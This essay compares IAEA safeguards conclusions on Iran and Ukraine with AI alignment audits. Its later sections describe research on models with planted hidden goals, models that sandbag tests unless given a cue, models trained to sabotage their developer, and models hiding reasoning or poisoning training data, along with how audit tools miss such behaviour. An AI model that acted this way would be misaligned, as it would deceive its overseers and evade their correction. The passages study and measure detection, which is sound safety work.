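South Africa and South Korea both wanted the IAEA to clear them. Iran had an even clearer reason after 2015, because the UN Security Council had agreed to lift some restrictions on the country early if the agency drew the broader conclusion. The agency never drew it, and since June 2025 it has been unable to account even for uranium that Iran had declared. Ukraine had the broader conclusion but lost it during wartime, though the IAEA reported no sign that Ukraine was hiding anything.

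### A finding or a date

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or nuclear deal, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Six earlier resolutions already applied to Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council began to impose its demands and sanctions after the IAEA's Board reported Iran to it in 2006 for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared activities.

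The six resolutions lapsed in January 2016, once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps it had promised, and milder restrictions replaced them. The Council asked the agency to report as soon as it reached the broader conclusion for Iran. That report would end several of the milder restrictions immediately. Otherwise they would end on fixed dates, counted from 18 October 2015.

| Restriction | Fixed end date | Would the broader conclusion have ended it sooner? | What happened |
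|---|---|---|---|
| UN limits on trade in major weapons; travel bans | October 2020 | Yes | Ended on the date; returned in September 2025 |
| UN limits on ballistic missile work and trade; asset freezes | October 2023 | Yes | Ended on the date, though the EU and the UK kept their own measures; returned in September 2025 |
| Security Council approval for nuclear-related sales to Iran | October 2025 | No | Older, stricter rules replaced it in September 2025 |
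| The deal's own limits on enrichment (3.67 per cent) and on the stock of enriched uranium (300 kilograms) | January 2031 | No | Iran began to exceed both in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal |

The finding could therefore speed up relief but not delay it. At Japan's pace, four and a half years from the start of the AP, Iran would have received the conclusion in mid-2020, only a few months before the arms restrictions were due to end but more than three years before the missile restrictions were. At the UAE's pace, it would have received the conclusion in about 2028, after all the UN dates had passed.

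Including a date protects a state from an inspectorate that never reaches a decision, and from governments that might press the inspectorate not to reach one. It also protects the inspectorate, whose hesitation would otherwise keep sanctions in place year after year. The disadvantage is that relief arrives even if no one has established that the programme is peaceful, as it did in October 2020 and October 2023.

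The Council also treated an annual finding as permanent, since one report was enough to end the restrictions. If Iran had received the conclusion for 2019 and lost it for 2021, that loss alone would not have brought the restrictions back.

The restrictions could return only through a separate procedure, known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another had seriously failed to carry out its commitments. The old sanctions then came back unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to prevent their return.

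France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so the six old resolutions returned at the end of 27 September, three weeks before the last UN date. Under Resolution 2231, their return cancelled the terminations due on that date. Iran, Russia and China reject the snapback as invalid, but the IAEA now reports on whether Iran is complying with the restored resolutions, which require it to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water work.

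### Why the agency never drew the conclusion

Iran has had a CSA in force since 1974, but it has never ratified an AP. It signed one in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, then again under the nuclear deal from January 2016 to February 2021. The agency's wider access therefore depended on a policy that Iran could reverse at any time.

Iran applied the AP for slightly longer after 2016 than Japan had before receiving the conclusion, so time was not the only obstacle. In September 2020, according to Crisis Group, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that the agency was still verifying Iran's declared material and evaluating whether Iran had undeclared material or activities. Inspectors had just used complementary access to take environmental samples at one of two suspect locations and were due at the other later that month.

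By then the agency had been asking Iran about undeclared locations for more than a year. Inspectors had found uranium particles that do not occur naturally, so somebody must have processed the uranium or brought in contaminated equipment. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, Grossi reported that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for what inspectors had found at three of these locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency assessed that all three had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

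The agency also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. Somebody then removed items from the site, and the agency does not know where they went. The agency could not account for some of the uranium involved in undeclared experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, where Iran made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000.

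The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material from the three sites, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. In the first two cases, the failure to report it would be serious but largely in the past. If Iran still has the material outside safeguards, the broader conclusion would be false.

South Korea had also concealed experiments, but it eventually gave inspectors an account they could test against physical evidence. In June 2025, the Board complained that Iran had sanitised locations and still claimed, contrary to the agency's findings, to have declared everything. Iran's explanations therefore did not help the IAEA work out what had happened to the material.

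In the same report, the agency said it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. This is only weak evidence in Iran's favour, because inspectors probably had little chance of detecting a new secret programme. Since February 2021, Iran has not updated its AP declarations, and inspectors have had no complementary access anywhere in the country.

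Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that a country's nuclear activities were no cause for concern as long as the IAEA was monitoring them. Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blog that follows safeguards, replied that the test is whether the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, which it will not do for Iran until the open questions are resolved. The blog's argument is stronger, because inspectors had found the particles at places Iran had not declared, which routine monitoring did not cover.

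### How the attacks broke the record of declared material

Until June 2025, the agency could at least keep track of Iran's declared uranium. Inspectors do not weigh and sample everything on each visit, because an item's earlier measurement still counts as long as seals and cameras show that nobody has moved it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over the undeclared sites. On the same day, Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

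The attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026). The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade (about 90 per cent) than to ordinary reactor fuel. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 from operating records.

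If Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium was all enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran had between ten and eleven significant quantities. By November 2026 the agency had gone seventeen months without verifying any of this stock, although its detection goal is one month.

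The agency has some indirect evidence. According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material is still at one site. Commercial satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images are a good reason to ask for access, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

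The agency accepted a similar gap at Fukushima, but there it had cameras on the site, and the fuel was too radioactive for almost anyone to remove. Iran kept its 60 per cent stock as uranium hexafluoride, which is far less radioactive, and workers could move it by truck in ordinary cylinders. The agency has no working surveillance at the bombed sites that could show whether they did.

If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure everything again, and they might still be unable to account for all of it. Suppose they recover all but 42 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium. The missing material would be less than a tenth of the stock, but enough for one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombs had destroyed it or buried it beyond reach, which might be true and could be hard to check in a collapsed tunnel. The attacks have thus given Iran a plausible innocent explanation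 for a shortfall.

Iran has declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, so it is not undeclared in the ordinary sense, but the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, though a senior diplomat said its location and status were unknown.

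States are supposed to tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, so that inspectors can examine the design early. This rule, known as modified Code 3.1, developed from the change the Board endorsed in 1992. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 and is now the only state with a CSA and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it. Under the older rule, a government can normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives to send design information, which leaves inspectors much less time to plan how to monitor the plant.

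### What the agency can still say about Iran

The EU told the Board in June 2026 that the gap in the IAEA's conclusions for 2025 covered material at several of Iran's facilities. The IAEA could therefore still make a finding about material elsewhere in the country. Inspectors had worked in Iran for almost half of 2025, and Iran later gave them periodic access to some undamaged sites.

Inspectors' access has since shrunk. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 declared facilities unaffected, but between February and June 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February, and the agency again stopped its inspections. On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement, but Donald Trump declared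 the memorandum over on 8 July.

In a report dated 13 November 2026, the agency said that it "is not able to conclude" that no declared nuclear material in Iran has been diverted (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published the report in Persian, correctly comments that this does not prove Iran diverted anything to weapons. The agency is saying that it lacks the evidence for either finding.

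The report also describes the ordinary verification that continues at Bushehr. Inspectors counted the plant's nuclear material in the autumn and prepared to verify its spent fuel before workers move it to a new dry store, probably in 2027. If they verify each load as it leaves the pond, they can follow the fuel to the store and keep continuity of knowledge. But Iran did not keep its 60 per cent enriched uranium at Bushehr, and Grossi confirmed at the Board's meeting on 19 November that inspectors had visited no other site in Iran in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

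### Iran's objections and the agency's reply

Iran's main argument is that the attacks caused the breakdown. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had committed no breach and that what others call non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli strikes. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) also reports that Iran suspended cooperation partly because the agency had failed to condemn the strikes. The attacks cannot explain the original finding of non-compliance, which the Board made the day before they began and which concerned places that had been under investigation for years. They are a more plausible cause of the later loss of access, because inspectors were working at Iran's enrichment plants until the bombing started.

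Iran also told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replies that a CSA remains in force and that a state cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The agency's legal position is strong, but it does not settle whether inspectors can safely enter a damaged tunnel, which the two sides dispute. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, while the four Western governments that proposed the resolutions say Grossi has found no technical reason to stay away.

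Danger at the bombed sites cannot explain why Iran has refused some of the agency's requests, because they would not require anyone to enter a bombed building. The agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. It has also asked for a written report on the affected facilities and their material, which Iran's agreement requires. It has repeatedly notified Iran of planned inspections at the Tehran research reactor, which the June 2025 attacks did not damage, but Iran has not admitted its inspectors.

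Iran could still object that disclosing the information is dangerous. In November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's enriched uranium. His reports go to the Board's members, including the United States, and the agency published the June 2026 report within a week. Iran would have good reason to fear that revealing where its surviving uranium was would provide a list of targets. In a letter of 3 November 2026, it cited the American president's public threats to attack its nuclear facilities again.

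This seems to me the hardest of Iran's objections to dismiss, although a government that had moved the uranium for a weapon would say the same thing. The agency could probably reduce the risk by keeping precise locations out of its reports. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks, but Iran ended the agreement on the day of the Board's November resolution. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that revisiting the agreement could help with the practical problems and that the agency would consider legitimate concerns about safety and security.

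Iran contested the Board's latest resolution in an explanatory note of 1 October 2026. It apparently also argued that the questions about its past were closed long ago, since Grossi replied by distinguishing the present issues from those in a 2015 IAEA report. He said the 2025 and 2026 resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and that Iran had not explained. His answer is reasonable, because a decision based on the evidence of 2015 could not have settled questions raised by later samples.

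### Ukraine's lapse

An innocent state can lose the broader conclusion if inspectors cannot reach part of its declared material, as has happened to Ukraine during the war. The IAEA again did not draw the conclusion for 2025, but the EU praised the Ukrainian authorities' cooperation and noted that the agency had found nothing to raise a proliferation concern.

The agency still drew a narrower safeguards conclusion for Ukraine, which it could not do for the material at several Iranian facilities, although declared material was out of reach in both countries. The reason inspectors lack access affects what one should infer, even though the uranium is equally unverified whether an army or a government keeps them away. A government that refuses access may have something to hide, as South Korea did when it kept inspectors out of its laser centre. Ukraine is not refusing access, so an evaluator can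 infer almost nothing about its intentions from the gap in verification.

The agency also knows much more about the rest of Ukraine's nuclear programme. It can compare Ukraine's accounts with its own inspections elsewhere in the country, and Ukraine has an AP in force. Iran's unverified stock includes material that needs little further enrichment for a weapon. The amounts and the access differ enough to justify different findings, though outsiders cannot tell how close Ukraine came to losing the narrower conclusion too.

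Even if no one suspects Ukraine of hiding anything, losing the broader conclusion removes the usual basis for integrated safeguards, so the agency could have to do more in a country where the war already makes inspection difficult. Ukraine can do little to recover the finding by itself, because it cannot grant access to places it does not control.

Other states have lost findings too. One lost the broader conclusion in 2019, but the published summary for that year does not name the state, so readers cannot tell from it whether the cause was a war, an unanswered question or poor cooperation. States with outdated small quantities protocols lost a narrower conclusion when the IAEA changed its standard, even if they had done nothing new.

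### Who acts when there is no clean finding

A state may lack a clean finding because the IAEA never had enough evidence, because it had enough and lost it, or because it found that the state broke its agreement. Each situation calls for action by different people. Iran is in all three, for different parts of its programme.

| Situation | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Not established | The broader conclusion for Iran, which the agency has never drawn | The Secretariat continues its evaluation; the state can answer questions and bring an AP into force |
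| No longer established | The broader conclusion for Ukraine; the whereabouts of Iran's declared 60 per cent uranium | The Secretariat reports the gap and tries to measure again; whoever controls the site has to let it in |
| Violation found | Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites | The Board finds non-compliance and reports it; the Security Council decides on any penalty |

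Unlike the broader conclusion, a finding of non-compliance is made by the Board, whose members represent governments. They may reasonably weigh the effect on diplomacy as well as the evidence, but this gives an accused state grounds to call the decision political. Iran has done so, and Russia and China joined it in saying the report to the Security Council lacked a legal basis.

The Board can involve the Security Council without proving that a state diverted material. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, it can act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. It made that finding about Iran in June 2025, together with the finding of non-compliance, and about North Korea in 1993. This prevents a state from blocking action simply by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. In principle, the rule could also apply to a state like Ukraine,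 where inspectors cannot verify some material through no fault of the government. The Board's discretion is the main protection against that.

The Board can also delay acting on a finding. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board set no deadline for doing so in Iran's case. ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) says the Board postponed the step three times before voting on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution.

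A binding Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China can block new penalties. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP, in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), that the referral was "an exercise in futility". The UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier through snapback, which required no IAEA finding.

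## Blind audits of AI models with planted goals

Nobody can say how often the IAEA would miss a secret nuclear facility, because nobody has a set of countries for which the right answer is known. AI researchers can build such a set out of models. One team trains a language model to have a goal or habit and to hide it. Auditors who do not know what the first team did then examine the model and report what they think is wrong with it. Over many models, the share of planted goals they find is a detection probability, like the one inspectors calculate for a plutonium store. If some of the models have nothing planted, researchers can also count how many the auditors wrongly report as having a hidden goal or habit.

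Researchers call this exercise an auditing game. They call the specially trained models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. An alignment audit is a structured investigation of a model for goals or tendencies its developers did not intend.

### What auditors can examine

In behavioural tests, auditors question the model and set up situations in which a hidden goal would change its behaviour. They can also write the first words of its answer, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned not to reveal something as an assistant may still reveal it in another role. These tests need little special access, but they cover only the situations the auditors thought of.

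Some auditors can also read the training data, the examples from which the model learned. If the goal came from those examples, it may be easy to see in them. A frontier model is trained on far more data than anyone could read, so auditors have to search or sample it.

Auditors who have the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can inspect its internal representations. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Several tools help auditors interpret activations, though each can give wrong results. A probe is a simple classifier that scores activations for some property, such as dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, which researchers label by the kind of text that triggers them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary English.

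### The first game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, which automatically scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how teams who did not know this goal searched for it using behavioural tests, tools for inspecting internal representations, and analysis of the training data.

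*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted goal. According to the DeepMind account, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

The three successes in four attempts were good evidence that an audit can work, but weak evidence of how often audits succeed. Even if the four teams had been identical, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also examined only one planted goal, and a single failure is weak evidence about which kind of access matters most.

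The game could not produce a false-alarm rate either. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) points out that the model was certain to be misaligned, and the auditors had to work out how. The IAEA has the harder task of examining countries where there may be nothing to find.

People who have learned a model's planted goal can't repeat the same blind audit, which makes human trials slow to repeat. Researchers therefore began to use AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out the investigation. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three such agents, which between them uncovered a planted hidden goal, built behavioural tests and found worrying behaviour. Anthropic was already using them to help audit its Claude 4 models.

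### How often auditors find what was planted

The newest figures, from October 2026, measure the detection of single lies rather than the success of whole audits. *Telling FIBS* (2026) covers eight models with hidden goals and compares each model's lies about its goal with its honest answers on other matters. It sets each detector to flag at most 2 per cent of the honest answers. For the median model, an activation oracle caught 43 per cent of the lies, a probe 40 per cent, and the model's own report on itself 39 per cent.

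An auditor who misses more than half of the lies could still identify a guilty model by asking many questions. If 40 of every 100 denials were flagged for a guilty model and two for an innocent one, the two would be easy to tell apart. But the researchers set the threshold separately for each model, using answers they knew to be honest. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to guess which answers to use. Inspecting the activations also did hardly better than relying on the model's own report, which is discouraging because a model that concealed its goal more consistently could presumably lie in that report too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a way of training models to report what they had learned in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which might make such reports more useful.

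AuditBench tests the whole process of finding out what is wrong with a model. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, while others are closer to bad habits, such as inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

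The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which uses a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

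Ten guesses is a generous allowance, because if a real auditor reported ten suspicions and nine were wrong, someone would have a lot of work to do to find the right one. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might well do better.

Suppose again that a model has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a goal before an audit, and that models without hidden goals always pass. Passing an audit that detects 58 per cent of hidden goals would reduce that chance to about 4.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 22.2 per cent, the chance would still be about 8 per cent.

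Ten independent audits would find a planted behaviour almost 99 per cent of the time if each had the average 35.5 per cent chance of success, but that chance varies widely with the behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but in one group of models it identified a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, ten audits would find the bias less than half the time. Auditors who do not know which kind of goal they are looking for therefore cannot tell how much evidence repeated clean results provide that a model has no hidden goal.

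Varying the method helps more. When the agent could also use an activation oracle, it found the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 audits. Giving it summaries of conversations designed to provoke misconduct instead lowered its overall success to 30.9 per cent, but more than doubled how often it noticed models that deferred to mistaken users. An audit that combined several methods could therefore detect more kinds of goal than any one tool's average success rate suggests, provided the agent did not neglect one line of inquiry for another.

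### Innocent models and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has something planted in it, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing planted. Two smaller experiments included such models and produced opposite results.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two innocent versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

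He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. He thought each saboteur was more than 97 per cent likely to be trying to sabotage the company, and put each innocent model below 50 per cent. The agent's summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the agent left it out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores.

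The test was deliberately easy in one respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. One mentioned its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" in its written reasoning. A clean result from this audit is therefore decent evidence against clumsy sabotage, but much weaker evidence against a model that hides its aims or recognises that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder game with partners from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. It was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests to hide how capable it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the red team trained two models to underperform unless they received a particular cue. The red team also prepared three models that did not sandbag, two of which had odd but harmless habits, such as switching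 languages in the middle of their reasoning. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine the models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
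| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three innocent models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The harmless habits looked suspicious, while Cedar's poor results looked like a lack of ability. The probes pointed towards deception in one of the sandbagging models and would have improved the team's estimates somewhat. But they also reacted to harmless habits, and the team did not rely on them.

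When the blue team trained Cedar on one correctly worked example from a test, its score rose sharply, which suggested that it had the ability all along. The researchers later found that a single example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so a jump in the score didn't prove sandbagging. Meanwhile, the team had lowered its initially correct estimate for Oak, and it ended with two correct answers out of five.

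Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody can derive a detection rate from so few models and one blue team. But the game shows that counting only the hidden behaviours found can be misleading. In the first phase, the team flagged one of the two models with hidden behaviours, which sounds like a 50 per cent detection rate, but it also flagged every model without them, so its flags were worthless as evidence.

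### What more access adds

Egler and colleagues measured most directly how much different kinds of access help auditors. They studied customers who fine-tune a company's model to remove its safeguards. This is a different problem from a model with its own hidden goal, but auditors face a similar search. Their agent audited eight maliciously altered models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and gave every audit a risk score. The table shows the share of malicious-model audits that the agent flagged at thresholds set to allow different false-alarm rates.

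| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the original and altered models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Conversation and data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Conversation, data, and harmful requests adapted to what it found | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
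| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Conversation alone was nearly useless because most of the altered models misbehaved only in response to particular inputs. The agent learned from the data what those inputs might be, and it gained most when it could use that knowledge to design a test.

The figure of 56.2 per cent is uncertain because it depends on a small number of audits of innocent models. There were only 100, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about one mistaken accusation. If no mistaken accusations are allowed, detection with all the tools falls to 6.2 per cent. The 100 audits also covered only five innocent models, and adding a sixth could change the result considerably.

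False alarms matter more when there are more innocent models. If one customer in a hundred were malicious, an audit that caught 56.2 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be right in only about 36 per cent of its accusations. A developer with a handful of frontier models a year could tolerate a far higher false-alarm rate, as long as it investigated every alarm. Searching the data would be harder, because the developer would have to cover a model's whole training history, whereas Egler and colleagues gave their agent one customer's file.

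Access to the weights has helped less than expected. In AuditBench, the five tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's success rate in the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but slightly lowered it among models with stronger training against confession. One tool altered activations to make the models more honest, but they then often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false confessions, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

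Some of this was the agent's fault. When a model cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better agents might learn more from the same evidence, so these results are weak evidence of what auditors could eventually learn from the weights.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

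Developers worry mainly about goals that emerge by accident during ordinary training. Whether the measured rates apply to those goals depends on how closely planted goals resemble them.

There is good reason to think planted goals are easier to find than unplanted ones. Researchers usually install them by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow subject, which can leave traces of that subject in the model's activations even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor need only notice that the subject is out of place. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, on behaviour that nobody had planted.

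In one case, a model misread a short piece of code because of the names of two variables. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in 1 of 30 with neutral ones. The researchers gave an AI agent many such cases and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the transcript did. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them.

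This is a reason not to assume that success with planted behaviour will carry over, but it leaves open whether audits could find hidden goals. The code error depended on a detail of one prompt, whereas a lasting goal would affect many different conversations and might leave a more general trace, as a planted one does.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. An activation oracle led an AI investigator to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers had instead worked the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how an accidental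 goal might arise.

The tools also generally worked better when they could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Auditors of a frontier model may have no such version, because an accidental goal could have emerged at any stage of training. The tested models were small and their quirks trivial, so the exact percentages will not apply to frontier models, but a fourfold difference between training methods is large enough to take seriously.

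Planted goals could also be harder to find than accidental ones. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to win and could train its models directly to deceive. A model with an accidental goal might have had no such training, and if it had to work out how to pursue the goal, it might do so in written reasoning that auditors could read. Taylor and colleagues note that their training method ruled out such reasoning, but also that a model that reasons about its situation could adapt to the audit, which their models could not do.

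Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models that other researchers had released and found that some had lost much of their ability to converse or reason normally. Across 19 models, the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's likely next words partway through its computation, revealed the planted quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If damage obscures the quirk, auditors would find the same quirk more easily in an undamaged model. The correlation cannot establish this, because the training method could affect both how much knowledge a model keeps and how clearly the quirk shows.

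The published success rates for tools that inspect activations are probably too high for goals that arise by accident, because the tools did much worse in the only experiments that approach realistic conditions. It is unclear whether the rates for behavioural tests are too high or too low. A goal that a model makes little effort to hide should be easier to find than most of the goals in AuditBench, but a capable model that was actively scheming could be harder to catch than any model in AuditBench.

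The rates may also become outdated as models improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model in which true alignment falls from 90 to 48 per cent as AI systems grow. If the chance of detecting failures also falls with size, the alignment that audits report can stay roughly constant. The figures follow from the paper's assumptions and are not a forecast, but a series of equally good audit results could mean either that the models were still safe or that auditors were missing more failures. Developers could check by planting new goals in each generation of models and measuring the detection rates again. Anthropic did something close to this when it built its saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it had released only four months earlier.

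## Developers' graded statements about misalignment risk

Anthropic draws on audits of this kind when it judges how much risk its models pose. Since October 2025 it has published that judgement as a grade, such as "very low". These grades are the AI developer statements most similar to the IAEA's broader conclusion. However, the IAEA looks for any sign of undeclared material or activities, whereas Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe by acting in ways the company did not intend. A model with a hidden goal could therefore still receive a low risk grade if it was too unreliable, or too closely watched, to do much harm.

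### The first grade

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) graded Claude Opus 4 on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting by itself does something misaligned that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The grade does not cover harm that people cause on purpose with the model's help, or everyday faults such as flattering the user. They treated the exercise as practice for duties that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling catastrophic risks.

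The report put this risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". In the full text, Anthropic (2025) supports the grade with three claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks that require more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

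Only the claim about stable goals concerns the model's motives. The other two concern its abilities, and evidence for them was easier to collect. SHADE-Arena, for example, tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful task while doing an ordinary one. When Opus 4 reasoned at length, it kept mentioning the harmful task in its written reasoning, which made it easy to catch.

The report then works through nine pathways to catastrophe, much as the IAEA works through acquisition paths. In one, the model plants weaknesses in code to help a later misaligned model, and in another it poisons the later model's training data. For each pathway, the report estimates how much reassurance the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and monitoring each provide. Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would leak company secrets, which it also considered the pathway furthest from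 direct catastrophe. It gave no probability for the overall risk because it did not think the pathways were understood well enough for its staff to agree on one.

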